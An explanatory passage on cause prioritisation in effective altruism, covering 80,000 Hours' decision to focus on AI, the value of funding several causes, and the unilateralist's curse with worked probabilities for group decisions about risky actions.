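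An organisation has to review its own focus, and its staff may be reluctant to decide against work they chose. If they do decide to return to other areas, there may be little left there to build on. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its decision to focus on AI would leave other areas more neglected, and it encouraged people to start new advice services for them. A commenter replied that newer projects could not quickly replace 80,000 Hours' experience and reputation, and would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. 80,000 Hours answered that it had to decide how to use the staff and website it already had. One reason Karnofsky gave for working in several causes at once is that a funder that keeps experienced staff in each can expand whichever later looks best.

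### When one person can act for everyone

Most of these methods encourage some people to ignore the majority. This is fairly safe when a mistake wastes only their own time or money, but some actions affect everyone as soon as one person takes them. 80,000 Hours quotes an example from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Thomas Douglas, in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain. Most of the scientists think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

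When any member of a group can act alone, the least cautious member decides for the whole group, even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people are considering a harmful action, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If any of them can act alone, the chance that someone will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they act only when at least six agree, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000.

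They recommend that the scientists follow a majority vote, and 80,000 Hours suggests going with the median view on risky actions. Requiring everyone to agree would go too far, because if each of the ten had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial action, at least one would block it 65% of the time. A vote helps less when people's mistakes are not independent, for example because they all relied on the same flawed article.
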